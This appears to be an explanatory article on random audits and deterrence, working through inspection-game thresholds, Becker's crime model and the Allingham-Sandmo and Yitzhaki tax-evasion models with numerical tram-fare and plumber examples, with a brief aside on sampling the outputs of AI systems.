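# Random audits and inspections as deterrence: tax enforcement, nuclear safeguards and AI systems

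## What is a random audit, and how is it supposed to deter?

A random audit is a check of a tax return, a site or something else under oversight that the inspector has picked at random. In a targeted audit, something specific prompts the check, such as an unusually large deduction on a tax return. Inspectors sample because they cannot look at everything. Tax authorities examine a fraction of returns, ticket inspectors board a few of the day's trams, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, has a limited number of inspectors. The share of returns, sites or trips they check is the audit rate. They all hope that the checks will also influence the people and states they do not check this time. Developers of AI models, who cannot read every output of their systems, might hope for the same effect, but a model may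 not form expectations about checks or act on them.

The theory comes from both economics and game theory. Economists built on Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and law enforcement, while game theorists started with arms control inspections. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) dates the first serious attempts to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of these inspections.

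### Approval, detection and deterrence

A check can stop a violation before it happens (approval), find it afterwards (detection), or discourage people from trying because they fear being caught (deterrence).

Approval means that an act cannot go ahead until someone has permitted it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a restaurant that may not open before a safety inspection. A simpler example of his is a fence around a reservoir, which works even on people who don't know the penalty for polluting the water. The drawback is that approval has to cover every case, because a guard who stops only one visitor in twenty lets the other nineteen in. Shavell illustrates the burden by imagining a police officer in the passenger seat of every car to prevent each bad turn. He thinks prevention is worthwhile mainly where penalties work badly,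 because violators are hard to catch or have too little money to pay. It also suits cases where the authority knows more about the danger than the people who cause it. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US Congress's audit office (GAO) publishes for federal managers, puts new emphasis on preventive controls.

Detection comes after the act, and it is useful apart from any deterrence. The tax authority recovers money, and discovering a theft of nuclear material early enough may leave time to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on treaty verification, models this with a "critical time", the longest a discovery can be delayed and still serve the purpose of the agreement. But random sampling detects only the violations in the sample. An authority that audits 5% of returns at random, and finds all the unpaid tax in them, recovers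 about 5% of the total unpaid tax.

Rare checks can be expected to achieve much because deterrence can also reach the 95% of cases that go unchecked. Avenhaus lists deterrence as the inspector's first aim, with detection as the fallback if it fails. The two are easy to confuse when measuring success, as happened in Munich in 1997, when the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on the local transport network brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that a single inspector would bring in far more than he cost, since many passengers would ride without a ticket and he would always find people to fine. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines to collect. Low revenue from fines can therefore mean either that the threat works or that the inspectors are bad at finding violators, and it is impossible to tell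 which from the revenue alone.

### The deterrence threshold

Take a party that can comply or violate, and measure everything from the position of a complier, so that compliance is worth zero. A violator who gets away with it is better off by g, the gain. A violator whom the inspector catches is worse off by F, the loss. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that a given violation comes to light. The average result of violating is then

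(1 − p)g − pF.

A risk-neutral party, meaning one that cares only about averages, complies when this is below zero. That happens when g is smaller than p(g + F), or

p > g/(g + F).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. Exactly at the threshold the party has no reason to prefer either course.

Suppose a tram ticket costs 3 and the charge for riding without one is 60. A fare dodger gains 3 on each trip without a check. When an inspector catches him he pays 60, but he would have paid 3 for a ticket anyway, so F is 57. The threshold is 3/(3 + 57), or 5%. Over a hundred trips, an honest passenger spends 300. With a detection probability of 5%, the dodger pays the charge five times on average and also spends 300. On average, he spends 120 at 2% and 600 at 10%.

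Avenhaus reaches the same result for Munich, where the rate of checks that leaves passengers indifferent equals the fare divided by the fine. He reports that the network's real figures came close to this. His model of a state under an arms control treaty has the same structure, with the benefit of an undiscovered violation in place of the fare and the sanction in place of the fine. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to g, so if the loss is 19 times the gain, it is 5% for both a tram ride and a company's tax bill. The threshold falls as F rises, which is the starting point of Becker's case for rare checks with heavy penalties.

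Checks can also wrongly flag honest people. When Avenhaus adds false alarms to the treaty model, the threshold rises, because compliance no longer guarantees a clean result. In the tram example, if a faulty card reader leads inspectors to charge one in ten valid ticket holders the full 60, the operator has to check about 5.6% of trips instead of 5%. If inspectors charged every passenger they checked, with or without a ticket, no audit rate would give passengers a reason to buy one.

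Few people are risk-neutral about a large fine. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A risk-averse passenger who faces a detection probability of exactly 5% buys the ticket, since he would rather lose 3 for certain than run a one-in-twenty risk of losing 60. A lower fine is therefore enough to deter such people, according to an encyclopedia entry on the legal reference site FindLaw. For them, g/(g + F) also overstates the detection probability that the inspector needs.

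### From the audit rate to the detection probability

The detection probability, p, is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit finds the violation. On a tram, p is nearly equal to the audit rate, because an inspector who asks for a ticket will notice if there isn't one. A tax auditor, however, may miss cash sales that a shopkeeper never recorded. If the tax authority audits 10% of returns and its auditors find half of the violations in them, p is 5%.

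Much of the standard theory of tax evasion leaves out this step by assuming that every audit is fully effective. Rablen (2014), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, argues that the step deserves more attention than the size of fines, which tax authorities can rarely change. With a fixed budget, an authority that audits more returns has less time for each and finds less in each, so doubling the audit rate does not double p.

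The multiplication is exact when an audit either finds the whole violation or misses it altogether. Rablen instead models audits that can uncover part of the hidden income, and then frequency and thoroughness are no longer interchangeable. Suppose a taxpayer hides income on which he owes 300, and must pay double the tax on whatever the auditor uncovers. If the auditor uncovers a third of it, he pays 200, which is 100 less than if he had declared honestly. F is negative here, so even auditing every return would give him no reason to comply. Thoroughness also matters, to a lesser degree, when an audit does leave the evader worse off than honesty would, because a risk-averse taxpayer fears a rare large loss more than a frequent small one with the same average.

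There can be further steps between a violation and a penalty. *Does Criminal Law Deter?* (Robinson and Darley, 2004) collects American figures from around 2000 that show how few offences end in punishment. Of some 3.4 million burglaries, the police heard of 52.5%. Arrests came to 8.4% of the total, convictions to 2.6% and prison sentences to 1.9%. If prison is the only loss that counts, p is 1.9%, and F has to be about 52 times g to deter a risk-neutral burglar. The figures are rough, since they combine several data sets and years. They are also rates per offence, and a burglar who keeps offending runs the risk each time. Still, they show that the chance of a penalty can be far lower than the chance that anyone notices the violation.

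### Actual and perceived probability

A passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket has to estimate p. He guesses the chance of a check from how often he has seen an inspector, what his friends tell him and perhaps a poster at the stop. This guess is the perceived audit probability, and he combines it with his view of how good inspectors are at their work to get the p he uses in his decision. If he believes that the operator checks one trip in ten, he pays, even if the true rate is one in fifty. If he makes the opposite mistake, he rides free, at least until the charges begin to arrive. An authority that quietly doubles its audits will find more violations at once, but it will deter more violations only when people notice the change.

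People's perceptions of their chance of being caught can also be more accurate than the official average. Avenhaus suspects that the Munich inspectors did not cover their costs partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised them before they could start checking. Those passengers knew that their real chance of being caught was lower than the network's figures implied.

Random selection is partly a defence against such knowledge. An inspector who rolls a die each morning to decide which line to visit is playing what game theory calls a mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Passengers who learn the odds still cannot tell whether the inspector will be on their line that day.

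However, the odds of inspection deter people only if they believe them, and an inspector who faces a law-abiding public is tempted not to inspect. Commitment is the ability to announce an inspection plan and have others believe it will be carried out. Rablen assumes that the tax authority has this ability and announces its plan before taxpayers decide what to declare. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) illustrates commitment with a roulette wheel whose odds the inspected party can verify. In the paper's basic two-player model, that party violates the rules if the announced probability of inspection is below the threshold and complies otherwise.

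### What the condition assumes

The inequality p > g/(g + F) is simple algebra. Whether it describes anyone's behaviour depends on four assumptions about the inspected party:

- It knows p, or at least has a guess at it.
- It cares about F.
- It compares the gain and the loss, weighted by their chances, before it acts.
- Somebody can make it bear F.

Robinson and Darley doubt that criminals usually meet the conditions on knowledge and comparison. They write that potential offenders often do not know the legal rules, and that those who do often cannot apply them at the moment of decision, for reasons such as the situation or intoxication. Where offenders do calculate, low punishment rates often make crime look worthwhile. Robinson and Darley accept that having a system of punishment deters crime, but they dispute that lawmakers can get more deterrence by adjusting the rules within it. Their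 evidence does not carry over directly to audits, because a company with a tax department or a state with a nuclear programme has more time to think than someone in a street fight. It is still a reason to check each assumption case by case.

A failure in the ability to impose F is harder to notice. Shavell notes that a fine does little to deter someone with little wealth. If the tram operator can never collect more than 20 from a certain passenger, F for him is 17, even if the notice in the carriage lists a higher fine, and his threshold rises from 5% to 15%.

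The derivation also assumes that the party knows whether it is violating. Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci (2021) describe a developer who reports a profit as a capital gain without being sure that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will agree. In the standard model, only the product of probability and penalty matters to him, so a higher audit rate and a higher penalty are equally bad for him. But an audit might uphold his position and settle the question for future years too, so a higher audit rate, unlike a higher penalty, may not be bad for him. The threshold fits best where both sides know beforehand what counts as a violation, as they do with a tram ticket.

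## Why might rare checks with heavy penalties be enough?

Because the deterrence threshold falls as the loss F rises, a tram operator that charges fare dodgers more can check fewer trips. If a ticket still costs 3, the loss needed to deter them rises from 57 to 297 when the detection probability falls to 1%, and to 2,997 when it falls to 0.1%.

| Detection probability | Loss F | Charge (g + F) | Checks per 100,000 trips |
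|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 60 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 297 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,997 | 3,000 | 100 |

In every row, a passenger who dodges the fare pays an average of 3 in charges per trip, so a risk-neutral passenger has no reason to prefer one row to another. The operator prefers the last row because it requires one-fiftieth as many checks as the first, and announcing a higher charge costs almost nothing. By the same arithmetic, one check in a million trips would be enough if the charge were 3 million.

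### Becker's argument

The economist Gary Becker worked out this logic for law enforcement in general. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, which came out in 1968 and again in a 1974 collection, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what he could get by spending his time and money on something else. Utility is a measure of how well off a given income leaves someone, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances. If the offence brings in Y and the punishment is as bad as losing an amount S, the expected utility is

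pU(Y − S) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For a risk-neutral person, utility equals money, so the expression becomes Y − pS. For a fare dodger, Y is the fare he saves, g, and S is the charge, g + F, which gives the same deterrence threshold as before.

Becker measures prison in the same terms by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value he places on his lost freedom. In this approach, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. Becker says the approach does not require perfect knowledge or instant calculation. Others have since applied it outside the study of crime, including Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), who use it to train language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*.

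The second half of the model concerns what the authority should aim for. Becker does not assume that it should stamp out crime, since catching people costs money too. He asks which combination of p and S minimises the total loss to society:

L = D + C + b × p × S × O.

Here O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with p. The last term is society's loss from the punishments. Society punishes p × O offences, the offender loses S from each punishment, and b converts his loss into a loss for society. For a fine, b is about zero because somebody else receives the money. For prison, b is above one because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers pay for the guards.

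Suppose offenders are risk-neutral and the authority halves p and doubles S. The product pS stays the same, so people commit as many offences as before. The harm and the last term are also unchanged, so the only change is that C falls. The authority can repeat this step, and the loss keeps shrinking as p approaches zero. Rablen gives the conclusion in its familiar form, "hang 'em with probability zero".

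Becker suspected that this saving explained why England and America combined harsh punishments with low conviction rates in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. More police, judges and juries obviously cost money, while the cost of longer sentences for the few who are convicted is less obvious.

### How much deterrence is enough?

Becker's optimum usually leaves some offences undeterred. In their dictionary survey of the field, *Law, Public Enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) start with the case where the probability of detection, p, is fixed. The best fine is then the harm divided by p, a formula they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If a factory's discharge does 1,000 of damage and inspectors detect one discharge in ten, the fine should be 10,000. The expected fine then equals the damage, so the owner will discharge only if doing so is worth more than 1,000 to him, and society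 gains on balance when he does.

When the authority can also choose p, Polinsky and Shavell find that the average fine should be somewhat below the harm. Owners who are only just deterred would gain almost as much from a discharge as everyone else would lose, so letting them go ahead does society almost no net harm, and the lower p saves money on inspectors.

This argument treats the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which is easier to accept when the offender is a factory than when it is a burglar. The economist George Stigler objected in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), asking what evidence there is that society places any value on the satisfaction a murderer or arsonist gets from his crime. He proposed instead that society wants as much compliance as it can afford. The case for high fines still holds under that goal, because they reduce the cost of achieving any given level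 of compliance.

### Why fines stay below the maximum

A fine cannot take more than the offender has. *Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) credits Becker with the result that the best fine for risk-neutral offenders equals their entire wealth. If the tram operator can never make a passenger more than 500 worse off, p cannot fall below 3/503, or about 0.6%. That rate is low only because a tram fare is small compared with what most people own. A builder who saves 50,000 by leaving out fire doors, and has at most 500,000 to lose, complies only if p is above 9%.

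*A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) finds that when some people are richer than others, the best fine may be lower than what most people own. The tram example shows one reason. Passengers who can pay only 20 are deterred when the detection probability is 15%. At that probability, a fine of 20 also deters the rich, so raising it to 3,000 would achieve nothing more. Prison can deter people who cannot pay a large enough fine, but it is expensive, and Polinsky and Shavell's survey recommends fining offenders as much as they can pay before imprisoning them.

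Rare, large fines also burden people with risk, which Becker's formula leaves out. Suppose a commuter makes 500 trips a year and never buys a ticket, when tickets for those trips would total 1,500. With a 5% chance of detection per trip and a fine of 60, he is fined about 25 times a year and usually pays within a few hundred of 1,500. With a 0.1% chance and a fine of 3,000, he has a 61% chance of paying nothing all year, a 30% chance of paying 3,000 and a 9% chance of paying 6,000 or more. The average is still 1,500, but a risk-averse person would much prefer the first system.

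Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, first showed that risk aversion can make a moderate fine better than the maximum. For example, if a passenger has 1,000 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, a common way to model risk aversion, then a 4.9% chance of a fine of 60 is as bad for him as paying 3 for a ticket. If the fine is 900, a 0.13% chance is equally bad for him, whereas for a risk-neutral passenger the chance would have to be 0.33%.

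At the higher charge, the dodger pays only 1.17 on average for each dodged trip, but the risk makes this as bad for him as losing 3 for certain. The remaining 1.83 is the burden of the risk, and nobody receives it. At a charge of 60, this burden is only 0.09. Becker misses this loss because he treats a fine as a transfer with no social cost, whereas Polinsky and Shavell include it because they measure welfare by everyone's expected utility. The loss would not matter if the threat stopped every violation, since nobody would bear the risk. But some people always go ahead, and the extra burden on them may outweigh the savings on inspectors.

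An offender may also have a choice of crimes. If the operator charges 3,000 for a missing ticket and also 3,000 for threatening an inspector, a passenger without a ticket risks no larger fine by threatening the inspector. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. The extra penalty for the worse offence provides *marginal deterrence*, which disappears when every offence carries the maximum.

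If penalties for lesser offences are kept low enough to leave room for heavier penalties for worse ones, some people will commit the lesser offences. According to Polinsky and Shavell's survey, the authority can also deter the worse offence more strongly by raising p for it, for instance by assigning more police to find kidnappers who kill their victims. Real enforcement seems to use both methods. In American figures for 1960 that Becker collected, convictions came to 57.9% of known murders and 13% of known burglaries. Murderers in state prisons served about ten years before their first release, and burglars served about two.

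A related difficulty is that a single audit can uncover many kinds of violation. A tax auditor who opens a return may find a small error or a large fraud, so both are about equally likely to be checked. Polinsky and Shavell's survey concludes that the fine should therefore rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for serious violations. If audits are frequent enough to deter large fraud, small errors don't need a ruinous fine.

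### Innocent people and reluctant courts

Mistakes spread the risk to people who follow the rules. Let r be the audit rate, a the chance that a violator goes free after a check, and c the chance that a check makes an honest person pay. The violator pays r(1 − a)(g + F) on average and the honest person pays rc(g + F). Only the difference between them deters:

r(1 − a − c)(g + F).

In this formula, from Polinsky and Shavell's survey, wrongly charging one more honest person in a hundred weakens deterrence as much as letting one more violator in a hundred go.

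Higher charges concentrate the losses from mistakes on fewer people. With the earlier faulty card reader (one false charge in ten checks) and an audit rate of 5.6%, about 556 passengers wrongly pay 60 over 100,000 honest trips. At a charge of 3,000, the audit rate can fall to about 0.11%, and 11 passengers wrongly pay 3,000. The total is about 33,000 either way. A risk-neutral public would have no preference, but few people would want to be one of the 11, and some might stop taking the tram. Polinsky and Shavell note that if people are risk-averse, the possibility of mistakes generally calls for lower penalties.

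Becker's argument also assumes that the authority can raise S without affecting p. He doubted this, since judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. He notes that English courts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom imposed the death penalty for less serious crimes, although the law provided for it. Suppose that courts uphold every charge of 60 but throw out nine in ten charges of 3,000. At an audit rate of 0.1%, p is then only 0.01%, and the average cost of a dodged trip drops from 3 to 0.30. To restore deterrence, the operator would have to check ten times as often, which uses up much of the saving.

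The public's sense of fairness limits fines in a similar way. In *The Fairness of Sanctions* (2000), Polinsky and Shavell add fairness to the standard model and find that the best fine is then generally not extreme, because people object to very high ones. Rablen thinks the need for proportionate punishment strongly constrains tax penalties in particular. He cites a 1978 survey in which respondents ranked tax evasion as only slightly more serious than stealing a bicycle.

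### Certainty or severity?

In Becker's model, when two policies have the same expected loss, the offender's attitude to risk alone determines whether a higher chance of being caught or a higher penalty deters more. A risk-neutral person responds to both equally. A risk-averse passenger with 1,000 to his name fears a rare, large penalty more than a frequent, small one, so severity deters him more.

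Someone who prefers risk responds the other way, so heavy penalties are a poor substitute for checking him. A passenger might, for example, find a charge four times as large only twice as bad. When the charge is 60, the operator has to catch him on 22% of his trips to get him to buy a ticket. Raising the charge fivefold to 300 lowers that figure only to 10%.

Becker noticed that people with experience in the courts generally thought certain detection mattered more than severe punishment. He quotes Lord Shawness, who in 1965 called it far more important. If this is right, Becker reasoned, offenders must on balance prefer risk, at least at the levels of punishment they face. In his model, such offenders accept a lower average income than they could earn in less risky legal work. Cutting the probability p while raising the penalty S in proportion then increases the number of offences, so the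 best policy can combine a substantial p with a moderate S.

The data available to Becker supported the same conclusion. Two studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and Ehrlich, compared American states on seven serious crimes. They found fewer offences where convictions were more likely and where punishments were harsher, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. But this evidence is weak, because the conviction rate is convictions divided by recorded offences. If the police in one state record more of its burglaries, its burglary rate goes up and its conviction rate goes down, even though the burglars have not changed their behaviour.

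Later reviews drew on much better studies and still favoured certainty. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the evidence for certainty is far more consistent than the evidence for severity. Almost all of the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of arrest, so the effect of making conviction more likely after an arrest is less clear. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) similarly found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better legitimate jobs, but far less evidence that it falls when sentences get harsher.

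These findings could hold even if offenders don't enjoy risk. Polinsky and Shavell point out in their survey that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of the brutality and the stigma, and that people care less about years that lie far ahead. Someone who gives little thought to the distant future will see little difference between a ten-year sentence and a twenty-year one, though he may still be quite cautious about money. Offenders may also know more about how many police are on their street than about the sentencing rules, in which case a longer sentence would not change the punishment they expect. Impatience would also make a quick punishment more effective than a delayed one of the same size, but researchers have studied speed much less than certainty or severity.

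The result on certainty carries over more easily to audits, since the chance of arrest corresponds closely to the detection probability. The weak response to longer sentences is a less reliable guide to fines, because doubling a ten-year sentence adds punishment that starts a decade later, while a passenger fined 300 instead of 60 pays the whole difference at once.

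## How much income would a calculating taxpayer hide?

A tram passenger either buys a ticket or doesn't, but a taxpayer can choose how much to cheat. A plumber who earned 100 may declare 90, 40 or nothing. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo built the standard model of this choice in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), which applies Becker's approach to a tax return. T. N. Srinivasan published a similar model in 1973, with a risk-neutral taxpayer instead of a risk-averse one.

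### The choice on the tax return

Allingham and Sandmo treat hidden income as a risky investment. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* compares the taxpayer to an investor who divides his money between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is the safe asset, because he knows what tax he will pay on it. Hidden income is the risky asset, because he pays no tax on it if nobody finds it and more than the normal tax if somebody does.

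Let W be the taxpayer's true income, t the tax rate and e the income he hides. If the authority finds the hidden income, he pays a penalty rate θ on it in place of t, and θ is higher than t. The model assumes that an audit finds everything, so the detection probability p equals the audit rate. After tax, he is left with

X = (1 − t)W + te if nobody finds the hidden income, and

Z = (1 − t)W − (θ − t)e if the authority does.

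An honest taxpayer keeps (1 − t)W, so the gain g is te and the loss F is (θ − t)e. The taxpayer chooses e to make his expected utility as high as possible:

(1 − p)U(X) + pU(Z).

Hiding one more unit of income saves him t if he gets away with it and costs him θ − t if he doesn't. He keeps going until the two sides balance:

(1 − p) × t × U′(X) = p × (θ − t) × U′(Z).

Here U′ is marginal utility, the value to him of one more unit of money. A risk-averse person values an extra unit more when he has less money. As he hides more income, X and Z move further apart and the possible loss matters more to him relative to the possible gain, so he may stop before he has hidden everything.

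When he has hidden nothing yet, X and Z are the same, so the two marginal utilities cancel. Hiding the first unit therefore pays if

p < t/θ,

which is the deterrence threshold g/(g + F) again. Sandmo points out that this condition does not depend on how risk-averse the taxpayer is. A gamble over a tiny sum adds almost no risk, so even a very cautious person will take it if the odds are good. Caution affects only how much he hides. It can keep a tram passenger honest below the threshold only because he cannot dodge a tenth of a fare.

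In the model, a taxpayer hides less income when the detection probability or the penalty rises. He hides more as his income rises if he has decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that he is more willing to gamble a given sum as he gets richer. A higher tax rate could increase or decrease evasion, because each hidden unit of income saves more tax, but the higher tax also leaves him poorer and therefore more cautious.

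### Yitzhaki's correction

In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki changed one assumption. Allingham and Sandmo had based the penalty on the hidden income, but many tax laws base it on the evaded tax. Suppose the authority collects the evaded tax plus a share s of it as a penalty. Then θ equals (1 + s)t, and hiding income pays if

p < 1/(1 + s).

The tax rate no longer appears in the condition or in the balance between gain and loss, which becomes (1 − p)U′(X) = p × s × U′(Z). At any tax rate, evading one unit of tax either gains the taxpayer one unit or loses him s units. A higher tax rate therefore affects his decision only by making him poorer. With decreasing absolute risk aversion, a poorer taxpayer takes less risk and so evades less tax.

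The income he hides falls even faster, because at a higher tax rate he hides less income for each unit of tax he evades. It would fall even if his wealth did not affect his willingness to gamble a given sum.

### A worked example

Suppose the plumber earns 100, the tax rate is 30% and the penalty is 75% of the evaded tax, which is the American civil penalty for tax fraud. His utility is the logarithm of what he has left. If he is honest, he keeps 70. If he evades an amount x of tax, he keeps 70 + x when nobody notices and 70 − 0.75x when the authority catches him. The balance condition becomes

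(1 − p)/(70 + x) = 0.75p/(70 − 0.75x),

and solving it for x gives

x = 70(1 − 1.75p)/0.75.

He cannot evade more than the 30 he owes, or less than nothing. Dividing x by the tax rate gives the income he hides.

| Detection probability | Tax evaded | Income hidden | Left if not caught | Left if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 100 | 100 | 47.5 |
| 40% | 28 | 93 | 98 | 49 |
| 45% | 19.8 | 66 | 89.8 | 55.1 |
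| 50% | 11.7 | 39 | 81.7 | 61.3 |
| 55% | 3.5 | 12 | 73.5 | 67.4 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The taxpayer declares nothing when the detection probability p is below about 39% and everything when it is above about 57% (1/1.75). Between these points, he declares another 5.4% of his income for each percentage point increase in p.

At 50%, a risk-neutral plumber would hide everything, because that gives the highest average, 73.75. The plumber with logarithmic utility values this gamble the same as a certain 68.9, which is less than the 70 he gets by reporting everything. If he hides 39, his average is only 71.5, but he takes much less risk, and he values this gamble the same as a certain 70.7.

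His benefit from evasion is therefore only about 0.7. *Tax Evasion And Tax Compliance* (Franzoni, 1998) calls this the "evasion rent", which is the average profit from evasion minus the burden of the risk. Here the average profit is about 1.46 and the burden about 0.73. The authority loses the full 1.46 on average, so about half of its loss benefits no one.

If the plumber had to hide either all of his income or none of it, he would comply once p passed 48%. Because he can also hide a small part, p must reach 57% before he reports everything. But in laboratory experiments that Franzoni reviews, people often hide all or nothing, so actual responses to p may be less gradual than the table shows.

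### Is an audit rate of 1% enough?

At a detection probability of 1%, the plumber hides all his income. He keeps 100 if he escapes detection and 47.5 if he is caught, an average of 99.5, compared with 70 if he reports honestly. Raising the audit rate to 2% or even 20% would not change his decision.

Stronger risk aversion doesn't change this result much. Economists measure relative risk aversion on a scale where logarithmic utility counts as 1. With a 1% chance of detection, the plumber would declare nothing unless his risk aversion were above about 6.6. At 10, he would still hide two-thirds of his income.

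With a 1% chance of an audit, the penalty would have to be 99 times the evaded tax to make the plumber report all his income. If he evaded the full 30 in tax, the penalty would be 2,970, nearly 30 years' income. Smaller penalties reduce evasion only once they are ruinous. The plumber hides everything until the penalty reaches about 2.3 times the evaded tax, at which point being caught would leave him with almost nothing. At ten times the evaded tax, he still hides 21 of his income, and being caught would leave him with about 8.

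This is Becker's combination of rare checks and heavy penalties, and it works in the model. Actual penalties are far lower. The usual American penalty for a careless understatement is 20% of the unpaid tax, which puts the threshold at 1/1.2, or about 83%, for a risk-neutral taxpayer. The plumber would hide all his income if p were below about 76%. The model therefore shows that audits deter evasion, but not that audit rates near 1% are enough with real penalties.

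The gap widens if audits miss some of the hidden income, as they do in Rablen's model. An audit that finds a share q of the evaded tax leaves the evader worse off than honesty would only if q(1 + s) is above 1. With a penalty of 75%, auditors have to find more than 57% of the evaded tax for audits to deter evasion at all. If they find 80%, the audit rate needed for full compliance rises from 57% to 71%. With a penalty of 20% and the same auditors, the plumber would gain from evading even if they audited him every year.

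Rablen also finds that a tax authority trying to raise as much revenue as possible from a fixed budget audits more people, less thoroughly, than would be best for compliance. It does so because it earns money from the evasion it finds as well as from what people declare.

### Do higher taxes lead to more evasion?

As Yitzhaki found, the plumber in the example hides less when the tax rate rises. If p is 50%, he hides 39 at a tax rate of 30%, 25 at 40% and 17 at 50%, and almost nothing as the rate approaches 100%. Under Allingham and Sandmo's penalty, a higher tax rate can make him hide more. Suppose the authority charges 52.5% of hidden income, which is the same penalty as before at a 30% tax rate. Raising the tax rate to 32% increases his hidden income from 39 to 60, while under Yitzhaki's penalty it falls to 35.

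The result surprised economists, because high taxes seem an obvious reason to cheat. Balassone and Jones (1998) describe how critics called it counterintuitive and how economists then wrote many papers looking for assumptions that would produce the "intuitive" result instead.

The evidence is mixed, though more studies find that higher taxes increase evasion. Franzoni reports two analyses of the detailed audits that the IRS once carried out on large samples of returns. Clotfelter (1983) used the audits for 1969 and found that a 10% higher marginal tax rate went with 5% to 8% more underreported income, depending on the kind of return. Feinstein (1991) used the audits for 1982 and 1985 and found that higher marginal rates strongly reduced underreporting.

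In a single year, tax rates rise with income, so it is hard to tell whether people hide more because their rate is higher or because they are richer. Feinstein compared people with the same income who faced different rates in different years, which makes his result harder to dismiss. He also found that, contrary to the model, income itself had almost no effect on how much people hid. Clotfelter, however, found that richer people hid more. In laboratory experiments, people declare less when the tax rate is higher, but Franzoni warns that the results depend heavily on the design of the game.

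Austria's television fee differed from state to state, which allowed a cleaner comparison. *Higher taxes, more evasion?* (Berger, Fellner-Röhling and colleagues, 2016) compared municipalities on either side of state borders and estimated that a 1% higher fee raised the evasion rate by 0.3 percentage points. This contradicts Yitzhaki's prediction only if the fine rises in proportion to the fee. If the fine is fixed, a higher fee makes evasion more profitable, and the model also predicts more evasion. Households also could only pay the whole fee or none of it.

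Denmark's cut in its top marginal tax rate from 63% to 56% had less effect. *Does the Marginal Tax Rate Affect Activity in the Informal Sector?* (Leth-Petersen and Skov, 2022) compared surveys from before and after the cut and found no change in undeclared work in the general population. Among men with vocational training and incomes near the threshold for the top rate, the share doing undeclared work fell. This fits the intuitive view, but these men were also deciding how much to work, and Franzoni notes that almost any prediction becomes possible once the model includes that choice.

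Reconsidering the penalty is one way to reconcile the theory with the data. Yitzhaki's result requires the whole loss from being caught to rise with the tax rate. Gahramanov (2009), in *The Theoretical Analysis of Income Tax Evasion Revisited*, drops the assumption that a higher rate necessarily increases the penalty payment, and finds an additional reason for higher taxes to discourage compliance. Shame has a similar effect, because embarrassment is a part of the loss that stays the same when the tax rate rises, while the gain from hiding income grows.

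Others have tried prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and gamble to avoid losses. Piolatto and Rablen (2013), in *Prospect Theory and Tax Evasion*, find that this reverses Yitzhaki's result if the reference point is fixed and being caught leaves the taxpayer below it. A higher tax then pushes him closer to a loss and makes him more willing to gamble. The reversal disappears if the reference point is what an honest taxpayer would keep, as many researchers assume, because that amount falls as the tax rises. Piolatto and Rablen also show that an earlier success of prospect theory depended on taking shame into account, which can reverse Yitzhaki's result in the ordinary model too.

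The detection probability may also depend on what the taxpayer does. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) models a contest in which a risk-neutral taxpayer's efforts to conceal income and the agency's efforts to find it determine the detection probability. In this model, a higher tax rate can either increase or reduce evasion.

### Audits that reach back to earlier years

An audit can expose old returns as well as the current one, so the threat is larger than in a one-year model. Allingham and Sandmo also considered this case. In the United States, the IRS generally has three years to challenge a return, six if the taxpayer left out a large part of his income, and no time limit for fraud.

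Suppose that each audit covers the current return and the two before it. The authority then has three chances to find the evasion on any one return. If it audits 10% of taxpayers at random each year, the chance that it eventually finds the evasion is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If each audit covers six returns, the chance is 47%. With a penalty of 75%, the annual audit rate that deters a risk-neutral taxpayer falls from 57% to about 25% with three returns and 13% with six. (These figures leave out interest, which would roughly cancel the advantage of paying later.)

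That is a large reduction, but it does not go as low as 1%. At an annual audit rate of 1%, the chance of discovery is 3% with three returns and 6% with six. With no time limit, the chance would pass 57% only after about 85 years.

Past evasion also affects how much a taxpayer hides now. Take the plumber at a detection probability of 50%, and suppose that an audit also covers last year's return. If he evaded 5.7 of tax last year, an audit this year would cost him an extra 10, including the penalty. With more to lose, he hides 17 of income instead of 39. If he evaded 10 or more of tax last year, he declares everything this year. Next year an audit would find no evasion in the previous year's return, so he goes back to hiding 39. He may therefore alternate between cheating and honesty. A plumber who plans ahead would hide less to begin with, because hiding income this year increases what an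 audit next year could cost him.

The incentive to be honest after a year of cheating is even stronger if the authority opens old returns only when it finds something wrong with the new one, because an honest return then keeps the earlier ones closed. A recession can also strengthen this incentive across the economy, since old evasion becomes large compared with people's reduced incomes. A tax amnesty can weaken future honesty, because people who have settled their old debts have less to fear from an audit.

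### Sandmo's own assessment

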